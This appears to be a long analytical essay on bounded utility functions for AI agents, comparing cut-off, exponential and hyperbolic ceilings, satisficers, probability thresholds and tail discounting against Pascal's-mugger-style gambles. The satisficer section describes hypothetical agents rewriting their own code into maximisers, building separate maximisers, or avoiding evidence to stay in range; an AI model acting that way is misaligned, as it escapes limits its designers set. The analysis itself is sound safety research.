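- The agent's utility depends only on its whole sequence of perceptions.
- The utility has no ceiling, and a program can confirm this from finite evidence. For any number, some finite run of perceptions guarantees a higher utility whatever follows. Every computable utility function without a ceiling meets this condition.

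Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility also has no floor, in the same sense, the expected utility is always undefined. The result holds after any finite history of actions and perceptions, provided that the utility is still unbounded given what the agent has seen.

The proof lists all programs and defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n outputs when given 0. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that produces one of these record numbers, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then supplies perceptions with at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments may shrink quickly, but no faster than some computable function does. So infinitely often, the utility is at least 1 divided by the probability, and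 the environment adds at least 1 to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge. These environments also don't respond to the agent's actions, so they contribute equally to every policy and hide any difference the agent could make.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the result, each of which drops one of the assumptions. The agent could consider fewer environments, have a utility function that no program can calculate, or value something other than its perceptions. De Blanc thought the assumption that an agent values only its perceptions was the most questionable, since it is like caring about your perception of your family instead of the family itself. The theorem doesn't directly cover a program that values actual paperclips, and whether such a program's expected utility is finite depends on the details.

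He suggests that bounding the utility may be the simplest solution. An average of numbers between 0 and c also lies between 0 and c, so expected utility is always finite, whatever the agent's probabilities. The argument for a ceiling is therefore strongest for an agent that gives every computable possibility some probability, and weaker for one whose designers have limited what it can believe.

### A raffle that saves lives

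The case against a ceiling comes mostly from ethics, where the quantity is something like lives saved. Beckstead and Thomas begin with a raffle. Someone has a 0.1 probability of drawing the golden ticket, and if they do, a machine saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% chance of failing, in which case it saves 999. The next saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each improvement multiplies the number of lives saved by ten in 99% of the cases where the ticket is drawn, and saves one fewer life in the other 1%.

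Each machine seems clearly better than the last. After 1,000 improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with a total probability of 0.099 and none if it fails. By transitivity, this machine should be better than the first. But a timid theory implies that, in some case of this kind, the first is at least as good, so it must reject one of the improvements. The argument is a reply to a natural defence of timidity, that even a small fall in the probability of a huge payoff is a serious loss, because here the payoff was unlikely from the start.

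With a ceiling of 1,000, the three functions give these results:

| Utility function | First machine | Last machine | First improvement refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 100 | 99 | 1st |
| Exponential | 63.2 | 99 | 3rd |
| Hyperbolic | 50 | 99 | 7th |

The agent with the cut-off refuses the first improvement, because it gives no value to the 9,000 additional lives but still counts the one it might lose. The other two agents rank the last machine above the first, but each refuses an improvement along the way. If the first machine saved 99,000 lives instead of 1,000, all three agents would rank it at least as high as a machine that saved any larger number with probability 0.099.

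A ceiling can produce similar results even without small probabilities. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a fair coin determines the outcome of each of two options. The first option gives 10¹⁰ years of happiness or one hour of misery, and the second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happiness or one hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years of happiness. They also object that a ceiling makes the value of helping people here depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies.

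Defenders of a ceiling can question the intuitions behind these cases. Beckstead and Thomas suggest, in defense of recklessness, that people may judge badly when payoffs are too large to imagine. That doubt applies to a machine that saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, but not to one that saves 10,000, which the agent with the cut-off also refuses. Raising the ceiling to a billion would remove that refusal, but it would also lower the threshold u(s)/c by a factor of about a million for small payoffs, so the agent would accept many more long shots. Designers face this trade-off wherever they set the ceiling.

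The objection is also weaker for goods whose units are not separate people. Few people would mind if a program stopped assigning value to additional paperclips, and Beckstead and Thomas allow that additional years of one person's life might have bounded value, though they doubt it.

### Prospects that are better for no one

Kosonen's objection applies to agents that value the total well-being of a population. A reader of the LessWrong post *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* proposed giving such an agent a ceiling by having it maximise the expected value of a bounded increasing function of total welfare, such as the arctangent. Kosonen proves that any agent of this general kind sometimes violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

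The conflict arises because the value of a change in one person's life depends on how well off everyone else is. Suppose Alice can either have a well-being of 10 for certain or bet on a coin toss, which gives her 17 on heads and 6 on tails. Whatever she chooses, the same toss gives other people a total well-being of 100 on heads and 0 on tails. Let the same function, with a ceiling of 100, measure both the utility of Alice's own well-being and the utility of everyone's total well-being, including hers.

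| Utility function | Alice, safe | Alice, risky | Total, safe | Total, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 10 | 11.5 | 55 | 53 |
| Exponential | 9.52 | 10.73 | 38.11 | 37.39 |
| Hyperbolic | 9.09 | 10.10 | 30.74 | 29.79 |

The risky option is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else, but under all three functions the agent chooses the safe one. Alice's possible gain comes when the total is already high, so it adds little or nothing to the agent's utility, while her possible loss comes when the total is low and counts almost in full.

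Giving Alice a different attitude to risk doesn't remove the problem if social utility has both a ceiling and a floor. Kosonen considers a coin toss that either raises or lowers Alice's well-being by the same amount. If society ranked this gamble at least as high as no change at every background total, each equal addition to the total would have to add at least as much utility as the one before, and there could be no ceiling. So society ranks the gamble below no change at some totals. By the same reasoning, a floor means that society ranks it above no change at other totals. Alice's own ranking doesn't depend on the total, so it must differ from society's at some totals.

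This result conflicts with an argument for utilitarianism by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if individuals and society all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and society also respects a Pareto principle, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights and no limit on the number of people, that sum has no ceiling. An agent could keep both the sum and the ceiling if it were certain of an upper limit on the population and on each individual's utility. Kosonen replies that the resulting ceiling might be so high that the agent would still pay the mugger far too much.

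*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) argues for unbounded utility from a related principle, that a prospect is better if it is demonstrably better for someone who is sure to exist and worse for nobody. From principles of this kind, the paper derives the view that prospects should be ranked by expected total welfare. This view has no ceiling, so it is reckless and faces Christiano's results about infinite lotteries. Principles that sound like "choose what is better in every respect" therefore support unbounded utility when the respects are people, and bounded utility when they are the parts of an infinite lottery.

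Kosonen doesn't conclude that utility should be unbounded. Ignoring very small probabilities, another way to avoid recklessness, also violates ex ante Pareto, so the principle gives no reason to prefer that approach to a ceiling. Valuing average well-being instead of the total would avoid the violation if each person's utility were bounded, but it can make adding miserable people better than adding happy ones.

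### Where the shape begins to matter

Most of these arguments apply equally to saturating and cut-off functions. Both have a probability threshold of u(s)/c, and both keep expected utility finite in the settings that de Blanc and Christiano consider. An agent with either function also refuses one of the devil's deals and one of the improvements to the raffle. The point at which it refuses depends on how quickly its function approaches the ceiling.

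Saturating and cut-off functions both meet the definition of timidity, but they differ in which payoffs lead an agent to refuse a small fall in probability. Under a saturating function, the agent always has some utility left to gain, so whatever payoff it holds, a larger prize could justify a small enough fall. The smaller the fall, the closer the payoff must be to the ceiling before no prize can justify it. Under a cut-off function, no prize can justify any fall, however small, once the payoff is on the plateau. An agent with c paperclips for certain won't accept a reduction of one part in 10¹⁰⁰ in exchange for any number of paperclips. Its threshold u(s)/c is exactly 1, whereas a saturating agent's threshold is always below 1.

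The functions differ more on the Pareto principle. Kosonen's account of the bounded function requires that more well-being is always better, which rules out a plateau. The table above shows that both functions conflict with the principle when prospects are risky, but the cut-off also conflicts with it when there is no risk. If the total is already above the ceiling and Alice could be made better off without making anyone else worse off, a saturating agent prefers to help her, while an agent with a cut-off is indifferent.

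A designer could add a rule that breaks ties in favour of the larger quantity, but the agent would then violate continuity. It would prefer 2c paperclips to c, and c to none, so continuity requires some mixture of 2c and none to be exactly as good as c for certain. But any chance of none puts the mixture's expected utility below c, so the agent ranks it lower. With no such chance, the mixture is simply 2c for certain, which the tie-breaking rule ranks higher. A saturating function ranks larger quantities higher without such a rule, so it keeps continuity.

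## Cut-offs on the expectation or on the probability

Two other rules treat tiny chances of huge gains quite differently from the cut-off function min(x, c), though they are easy to confuse with it because they can also look like ways of making an agent want less. One limits the expected utility instead of the utility of each outcome, and the other leaves utilities unchanged but ignores any outcome that is too improbable.

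### Limiting the average

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong gives the example of a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose level, the expected utility it will settle for, is 9. It is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It has no reason to turn the universe into paperclips or to keep recounting the ten it has. An agent that maximises the expected value of min(x, 9), where x is the number of paperclips, would have a reason to keep counting. A 90% chance of ten paperclips gives it an expected utility of only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and certainty would add another 0.9.

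A commenter wrote the satisficer's rule as min(E[x], 9), where E[x] is the expected number of paperclips, and contrasted it with E[min(x, 9)], the expected utility under a cut-off function. The commenter tested both on a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰¹ = 10, so the capped expectation is 9, the maximum. The satisficer therefore rates this gamble as highly as nine certain paperclips, although it will almost certainly end up with none. Under the cut-off function, 10¹⁰¹ paperclips count as 9, so the gamble is worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the agent makes nine paperclips instead.

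If the alternative is eight certain paperclips, an agent with the capped expectation prefers the gamble, because it values the gamble at 9 and the certain paperclips at 8. It will give up any sure amount s below 9 for a probability p of more than s/p paperclips, however small p is. The cap therefore gives no protection against improbable gambles unless a safer option already reaches the cap.

The capped expectation is not an expected utility. Nine paperclips for certain and twenty for certain both score 9, but an even chance of nine or nothing scores 4.5, while an even chance of twenty or nothing scores 9. This breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, so no utility function of the number of paperclips leads to the same choices. A LessWrong post, *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer*, asks for a way to turn a satisficer into an equivalent maximiser. The only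 one it offers is trivial, assigning a utility of 1 to worlds where the agent acts as the satisficer would and 0 to all others.

A reply to that post points out that "satisficer" has no standard definition, and that the usual description doesn't specify which option to take when several are good enough. The same question came up in the comments on Armstrong's post, where one commenter was sure that a satisficer would take 20 certain paperclips over a 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3. But both options have an expectation above 9, so the satisficer is indifferent and needs a tie-breaker. An agent with the utility function min(x, 9) does prefer the 20, because their expected utility is 9 and the gamble's is 8.1.

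### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Armstrong's argument concerns a satisficer that can rewrite its own code and has found a complicated strategy that would bring its expected utility up to the level. It could carry out the strategy itself or turn itself into a maximiser with the same utility function. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so becoming a maximiser gives at least as much expected utility. If the rewriting is simple, it is the easier way to reach the level. Armstrong allowed an exception where other agents punish maximisers. Otherwise, he concluded, designers who can't block every variant of this move should assume that satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers.

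This shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, but not that it must, a distinction Armstrong drew in a later post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*. A satisficer never scores a policy below one with lower expected utility, so maximising is always acceptable to it, but any other policy that reaches the required level is just as acceptable.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example where a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer with a level of 9, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she can't turn down 9, since 9 reaches her level, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so she can reach her level only by becoming a maximiser.

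The example depends on fairly exact numbers. If the losing prize is L paperclips, Sally expects (L + 9)/2 as a satisficer and (L + 10)/2 as a maximiser. Rewriting herself raises her expectation from below 9 to at least 9 only if L is at least 8 and less than 9. Under min(E[x], 9), which also rises as her expectation gets closer to 9, she rewrites herself whenever L is below 9.

Sally also wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and keep to it. She would plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong thought this strengthened his case, since such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. Another commenter replied that it does so only when nothing less than maximising will reach the required level. When several strategies reach that level, the satisficer can still choose among them with its original tie-breaking rule.

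One attempted repair was to also require the agent to keep its expected utility above the level in future. A commenter in the thread pointed out that once the agent reaches the level, it can blind itself or switch itself off, because its expectation can't fall if it receives no new information. Other commenters noted that a satisficer could leave its own code alone and build a separate maximiser, which might keep maximising after the satisficer had reached the level.

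### Satisfaction inside the utility function

The commenter who wanted satisfaction inside the utility function blamed Armstrong's result on how Armstrong described the agent. If the agent's utility is the number of paperclips and being satisfied at 9 is a separate rule, the agent will treat the rule as an obstacle and drop it when it can. They compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible, lives under the law and can stop the law from applying to him. Without a separate rule, the agent would gain nothing by rewriting itself.

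The objection holds for min(x, 9). With that function, Sally's expected utility is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 whether she takes nine paperclips or holds out for ten, so she has no reason to change. But the objection fails for the commenter's own formula, which capped the expected number of paperclips at nine. Before the toss, a plan to take nine scores 8.5 and a plan to take ten scores 9, so Sally still wants to become a maximiser. After she wins the toss, both prizes score 9 and she no longer cares which she gets.

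Armstrong and the commenter eventually agreed that they differed only over terminology, but the two designs do differ. Armstrong showed that a limit on expected utility doesn't stop an agent from maximising, while the commenter showed that a limit on the utility of outcomes removes the agent's motive to rewrite itself. This doesn't show that the agent is safe, since it may still take drastic action to remove the last doubt that it has its nine paperclips.

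### A limit on both sides

The same commenter also proposed a rule that gives a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise, which penalises too many paperclips as well as too few. An agent with this rule has a reason not to become a maximiser, because a maximiser would push the expectation above 11.

*Agents that don't become maximisers* shows that rules of this kind can lead to strange behaviour. Suppose an agent wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. It has three actions, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10. A random draw will remove one of them, and the agent has to decide beforehand what it would choose from each remaining pair. There are eight possible plans. Six rank the three actions consistently, but each has an expected utility below 4 or above 6. The other two are circular. In one of them, the agent chooses 5 over 0, 10 over 5 and 0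 over 10, for an average of (5 + 10 + 0)/3 = 5. If the agent doesn't randomise, it can reach its range only with circular preferences.

Armstrong admitted that the range doesn't exclude extreme plans either, since the agent can combine one with deliberate inefficiency. A 90% chance of a utility of 1 and a 10% chance of 0 has an expectation of 0.9, which satisfies an agent that wants its expected utility to be between 0.8 and 1. The agent may also avoid evidence that would move its expectation out of the range, such as by leaving a videotape unwatched. The 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expectation of 10, so it gets the maximum score under the commenter's rule. If the agent instead scored 1 only when it actually had nine or ten paperclips, the gamble would score 0.

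### Bernoulli's reply to Cramer

The other rule puts the cut-off on probabilities, and it is older than Cramer's cap. In a letter of 1714, Nicolas Bernoulli wrote that cases with a very small probability should be ignored, even if they offer a very large prize. For the same reason, he thought a ticket in a large lottery with one or two great prizes was worth less than its expected payout.

Cramer sent Bernoulli the capped solution, which made the St Petersburg game worth 13 coins. Bernoulli replied on 3 July 1728 that it missed the real reason why nobody would pay 20. He argued that people refuse because they are practically certain to lose money and a very small probability of winning a great sum doesn't make up for that, not because an infinite sum is hardly more pleasant than ten or twenty million coins.

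Bernoulli saw that, on his own view, finding the right price would require saying how small a probability must be before it counts as zero, and he thought this impossible. There is no good reason to ignore a probability of 1/100 but not one of 1/99.

He offered an estimate anyway, reasoning that a man who won't pay 20 coins must regard winning more than 20 as impossible. The prizes above 20 are 32, 64, 128 and so on, and their probabilities add up to 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32. So this man treats a probability of 1/32 or less as zero. He therefore also ignores the prize of 16 coins, which has a probability of exactly 1/32. The four remaining prizes each add half a coin to the expected value, which gives a price of 2 coins. In a letter to Daniel Bernoulli in 1732, Nicolas kept the prize of 16 coins and arrived at 2½.

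Cramer replied on 27 September 1728 that he had looked for a reason that would persuade him to refuse the game, rather than trying to guess why people refuse it. His solution also had the advantage that he could find his own limit of useful wealth by consulting himself, whereas he could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

In the St Petersburg game, a mistake about either limit costs about the same, since doubling the ceiling adds half a coin to the price and so does halving the threshold. But people disagree far more about the threshold. Kosonen lists three proposals:

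- The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day.
- The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at ages 47 and 37.
- The philosopher Bradley Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

If we count tosses as Bernoulli did, the game is worth 6.5, 8.5 and 25 coins under these thresholds. Cramer's point also applies to designing an artificial agent. The designer can ask how many paperclips anyone needs, but no equally natural question would settle the threshold.

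### Objections to a threshold

The simplest modern version of Bernoulli's rule drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose a machine makes anywhere from one to a million paperclips, with every number equally likely, and the threshold is 1 in 100,000. Each number has a probability of 1 in a million, so the rule drops all of them and leaves nothing to average. Treating outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome, which Kosonen considers, doesn't help here because each number of paperclips has a different utility.

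The rule can also favour an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. If a ticket offers a million dollars with a probability below the threshold, the rule ranks having the ticket no higher than not having it. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties solves that case, but Kosonen gives another in which it fails, with a threshold of 0.03 and utility equal to the number of dollars.

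| Option | Probability 0.49 | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.49 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 | 5.05 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 | 5.00 |

B pays at least as much as A in every column and more in one of them. But the agent ignores the $100 prize under both options, which removes 0.01 of A's probability and 0.02 of B's. A's score is then 10 × 0.5/0.99, or about 5.05, and B's is 10 × 0.49/0.98, or 5, so the agent strictly prefers A.

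An agent could ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, but Kosonen shows that this can make its preferences circular. In her example, the payoffs depend on a random number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores states with a probability below 0.02. Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise, option B always pays $10, and option C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise. The agent prefers A to B because 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 0.02, which is high enough to count, and A's expected payoff is $20. It prefers B to C because C's large prize has a probability of only 0.01. It prefers C to A because C pays different amounts on 1 and 2, which makes them separate states that are each too improbable to count, and C pays $1 more on every other number.

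A cut-off on probability also requires choosing a threshold. Beckstead and Thomas observe that with a threshold of 0.00001 and unbounded utility, an agent will still give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize. That is hardly less reckless than doing so for a 0.00001 chance.

Small chances can also add up. WIT, a research team at Rethink Priorities, retells a case from the philosopher Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. A billion people can each launch a missile at a moderate cost, and each missile has a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping the asteroid. If everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody launches. If all billion launched and the missiles succeeded or failed independently, they would have about a 63% chance of stopping it.

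WIT defends a narrower version of the rule, under which an agent may ignore probabilities too small to measure with its evidence, so the quality of the evidence sets the threshold. An agent facing Pascal's mugger has only a vague sense that the story is very unlikely and can't tell one tiny probability from another, whereas in the asteroid case it knows the chances. This answers much of the objection that the threshold is arbitrary, but the narrower rule doesn't cover the St Petersburg game, where the agent knows the probability of every toss exactly.

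### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the extremes of a lottery instead of its individual outcomes. They call the result tail discounting, and it works as follows for a threshold ε:

- A payoff is in the right tail if the probability of getting that much or more is below ε.
- A payoff is in the left tail if the probability of getting that much or less is below ε.
- The agent ranks lotteries by their expected value given that the payoff is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties.

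If a payoff straddles the edge of a tail, only the part of its probability outside the tail counts. The machine that makes one to a million paperclips now poses no problem, because the agent trims a small amount of probability from each end and averages the rest. In Kosonen's example, trimming 0.03 from each end leaves A and B with the same distribution of $0 and $10. They tie at about 5.1, and B wins the tie-break.

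Tail discounting still has a problem at the threshold. According to Beckstead and Thomas, it implies that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability a trillionth of a percent above it. An agent with a cut-off function also won't accept a lower probability in exchange for a larger payoff, but only once its payoff is on the plateau, whereas an agent that uses tail discounting refuses this trade for payoffs of every size, but only at the threshold.

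Kosonen's main objection is that tail discounting violates independence, so an agent that uses it will sometimes give something up to get what it could have had anyway. Suppose ε is 1%, and the paperclip program can choose between 100 certain paperclips and a 1.5% chance of a million. After trimming, the gamble is worth about 5,100, so the program takes it. Now suppose the program gets this choice only if a coin lands heads, and gets nothing on tails. Before the toss, its chance of winning the million is 0.75%, which lies entirely in the tail, so a plan to gamble scores 0 and a plan to take the 100 scores 50. The program foresees that it will gamble if the coin lands heads, so it would accept a deal that rules out the gamble and gives it only 90 paperclips on heads, even though it could have had 100 by choosing them. An agent with a cut-off function can't end up in this position, because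 it satisfies independence.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, either gives verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

### A ceiling set by a probability

Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent* uses a probability threshold, ε, to set a ceiling on each plan's utility. The ceiling is the lowest utility that the plan has a probability of at most ε of exceeding, and the agent treats anything higher as equal to it. The agent limits very low utilities in the same way, then picks the plan with the highest expected utility after clipping. Armstrong's reasons were that the problem comes from high utility combined with low probability, and that any fixed ceiling is arbitrary.

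In the St Petersburg game with ε at 1 in 20 million, the rule sets the ceiling at 2²⁴ coins, which is Cramer's cap and gives his price of 13 coins. But the ceiling varies from plan to plan rather than being fixed for the agent. If another plan offers a 1 in 10 million chance of 3↑↑↑3 coins, its ceiling is 3↑↑↑3 coins, and an agent whose utility is the number of coins will give up any ordinary sum for that chance.

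The agent's choices also depend on how it groups its decisions. Armstrong illustrated this with cheap coupons that pay 1 with a small probability. The agent declines a single coupon with a probability of 0.75ε. If it knows it will get the offer twice, it buys both, because the chance that at least one pays is about 1.5ε. If it has only a 50% chance of being offered a coupon with a probability of 1.5ε, it plans to decline, although it would buy that coupon if the offer were certain.

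A commenter objected that a self-driving car that ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 would overtake dangerously again and again, and would probably have a terrible accident after some 10,000 attempts. Armstrong's agent would count the combined risk because it chooses a plan for its whole future, but a simpler agent that applied the threshold to each manoeuvre would not. *Bounding the Long Tail*, a recent engineering preprint, proposes a threshold of negligible probability to protect AI agents from exploitation, so the choice between applying a threshold to whole plans and applying it to single decisions matters in practice.

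Another commenter thought the design was a mistake. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of utility for a probability ε/2 of an outcome with utility 4/ε. The expected gain is 2, but the agent declines. If declining is correct, the commenter argued, then the outcome was never worth 4/ε, and the designer should correct the utility function. Armstrong replied that people's values are firm for everyday events and tentative in extreme cases. Some people believe in unbounded utility but still want to refuse the mugger, and his rule lets them stay close to their simple model while limiting the risk of acting on it. The commenter's argument is strong if the utility function already records exactly what the designer wants, but Armstrong's reply is stronger if the function is only a guess about outcomes that nobody has thought through.

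### Three gambles compared

The table below gives each rule's score for eight certain paperclips and for three gambles that yield nothing if they fail. An agent takes any gamble that scores higher than the certain eight. The threshold ε for the two probability rules is 1 in 100,000, so an agent using either rule refuses the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance but accepts the 1 in 1,000 chance, however large the prizes are. Only the agents with a ceiling on the utility of outcomes refuse both long shots and still accept the 90% chance of ten paperclips.

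| Rule | 8 for certain | 10¹⁰¹ with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1,000,000 with probability 0.001 | 10 with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, E[x] | 8 | 10 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Capped expectation, min(E[x], 9) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Two-sided range, 1 if 8 < E[x] < 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tail discounting | 8 | 0 | 990 | 9.0 |
| Anti-Pascaline agent | 8 | 0 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Cut-off, E[min(x, 9)] | 8 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.009 | 8.1 |
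| Hyperbolic, E[9x/(x + 9)] | 4.24 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.009 | 4.26 |

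## What each agent pays for a long shot

An agent whose utility function has a ceiling won't stake eight paperclips on a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. But unless it has already reached the ceiling, it will give up some small fraction of a paperclip for that chance. The size of that fraction depends on the shape of its utility function and on how many paperclips it already has.

### A small fee

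Suppose an agent has x paperclips and can give up f of them for a probability p of winning an enormous prize, such as 3↑↑↑3 paperclips. Winning would raise its utility almost to the ceiling, c. Losing would leave it with x − f paperclips.

The agent's headroom is the ceiling minus the utility it already has. Write H(x) for the headroom of an agent with x paperclips. Winning cuts the headroom to practically zero, so after paying the fee the agent has an expected headroom of (1 − p) × H(x − f). It should pay if this is less than H(x), the headroom it has now. When the fee is small, each paperclip spent costs the agent its marginal utility, which is the slope of the utility function at x. The most it will pay is therefore about

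f ≈ p × headroom / marginal utility

The three functions give very different ratios:

| Utility function | Headroom | Marginal utility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, below the ceiling | c − x | 1 | c − x |
| Exponential | ce^(−x/c) | e^(−x/c) | c |
| Hyperbolic | c²/(x + c) | c²/(x + c)² | x + c |

With a ceiling of 10 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the prize, the highest fees in paperclips are:

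| Paperclips held | Cut-off | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 90 | indifferent | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | indifferent | 0.010 | 1.010 |

An agent with u(x) = x would hand over everything it has in every row.

A richer agent gains less utility from the prize and, except under the cut-off, also loses less by giving up a paperclip. Under the cut-off, every paperclip below the ceiling is worth the same, so only the gain shrinks and the fee falls. Under the exponential function, the gain and the value of a paperclip shrink at the same rate, so the fee stays constant. Under the hyperbolic function, the value of a paperclip shrinks faster than the gain. Between 10 and 90 paperclips, the headroom falls from 5 to 1 while the marginal utility falls from 0.25 to 0.01,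 so the agent pays five times as much for the same chance.

A bounded maximiser with a utility of x/(x + 1) takes little interest in improbable gains compared with an agent that has no ceiling, as the commenter who pictured it expected. But the number of paperclips it will give up for a long shot grows with its holdings and has no limit. At Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶, a hyperbolic agent with 10²⁰ paperclips gives up about 10,000 of them. This amount is a tiny share of its holdings, and the share falls towards the probability of the gain as the agent gets richer.

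### Functions with adjustable tails

The hyperbolic and exponential functions belong to a single family:

u(x) = c(1 − (1 + x/(kc))^(−k))

Every function in this family has a ceiling of c and an initial slope of 1. The hyperbolic function has k = 1, and the exponential is the limit as k grows. The ratio of headroom to marginal utility is c + x/k, so the amount an agent will give up for a long shot grows more slowly with its holdings when k is larger. With 90 paperclips and a ceiling of 10, the agent will give up about 100p paperclips for a long shot of probability p if k is 1, 55p if k is 2 and 20p if k is 9, compared with 10p under the exponential function.

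Economists describe the same differences in terms of risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion measures reluctance to bet a fixed amount, and relative risk aversion measures reluctance to bet a fixed share of wealth. *Pareto utility* (2013) recommends a two-parameter family of utility functions for analyzing catastrophic risks. In this family, absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, while relative risk aversion rises but stays below a limit. The formula above has both properties for any positive k, with a limit of k + 1. The exponential function has constant absolute risk aversion, and its relative risk aversion rises without limit.

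Negative values of k give cut-off functions, provided that the utility stays at c once it gets there. With k = −1 the formula is min(x, c), and with k = −2 it is x − x²/(4c), which levels off at c without a corner. The ratio is still c + x/k, so an agent with the smoother cut-off pays about p(c − x/2) for a long shot. As x grows, this amount falls half as fast as it does with min(x, c).

Within this family, an agent gives up less for a long shot as it gets wealthier only if it can reach its ceiling. With other saturating functions, this can happen even if the agent never reaches its ceiling. For example, if the headroom is ce^(−x/c − x²/(2c²)), which shrinks faster than the exponential but never reaches zero, the ratio is c²/(x + c). An agent with 90 paperclips and a ceiling of 10 would give up only about p paperclips.

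### Spare paperclips on the plateau

An agent with a cut-off at 10 and exactly 10 paperclips refuses to pay any fee, because losing would leave it short and winning would gain it nothing. With 1,000 paperclips, it can spend up to 990 without losing utility, but the prize still adds none. Paying and refusing then both have an expected utility of 10, whatever the probability and the prize, so the choice depends on the agent's tie-breaking rule.

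If the tie-breaking rule favours the larger expected number of paperclips, the agent is as reckless with its spare paperclips as an agent without a ceiling. It will give up all 990 for a probability p of winning more than 990/p paperclips, though it will never risk the last ten. If the rule favours leaving things as they are, the agent always refuses. If the agent picks at random, a mugger who keeps asking will eventually get all 990. The cut-off itself therefore protects only the paperclips below the ceiling from long shots.

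In practice, a program with the exponential function can end up in the same position. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 10(1 − e^(−x/10)) rounds to exactly 10 from about 375 paperclips onwards, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule too. At 1,000 paperclips, the function's actual headroom is about 4 × 10⁻⁴³. The hyperbolic function doesn't round to its ceiling until the agent has more than 10¹⁶ paperclips.

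### A mugger who keeps coming back

Suppose a mugger sells the agent a series of long shots, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. The agent pays the highest fee it will accept every time and never wins. With a ceiling of 10 and five paperclips to start with, it runs out after about 690 purchases with the cut-off, 500 with the exponential function and 405 with the hyperbolic. If it starts with ten paperclips, the agent with the cut-off never pays, and the other two run out after about 1,000 and 690 purchases.

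These numbers follow from the headroom. At the highest acceptable fee, (1 − p) times the headroom after a loss equals the headroom before the purchase, so each losing purchase divides the headroom by 1 − p. The agent runs out of paperclips when its headroom reaches c. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one purchase would have won by then is exactly u(x)/c, where x is the number of paperclips the agent started with. For the agents that start with five paperclips, this is 50%, 39% and 33%.

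By its own standards, then, the agent made a fair trade when it gave up its paperclips. It loses out if the mugger is lying and it keeps assigning the same probability to the mugger's promises after hundreds have failed. A competent reasoner would lower the probability after each failure. It would also notice that promises from one mugger aren't independent, since they are probably all true or all false. A second promise therefore adds almost nothing to the chance that at least one is true.

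### Staking everything

When the agent stakes all its paperclips on a single gamble, it needs a probability of winning above the same figure, u(x)/c. With a ceiling of 10, the required probabilities are:

| Paperclips held | Cut-off | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.99 |

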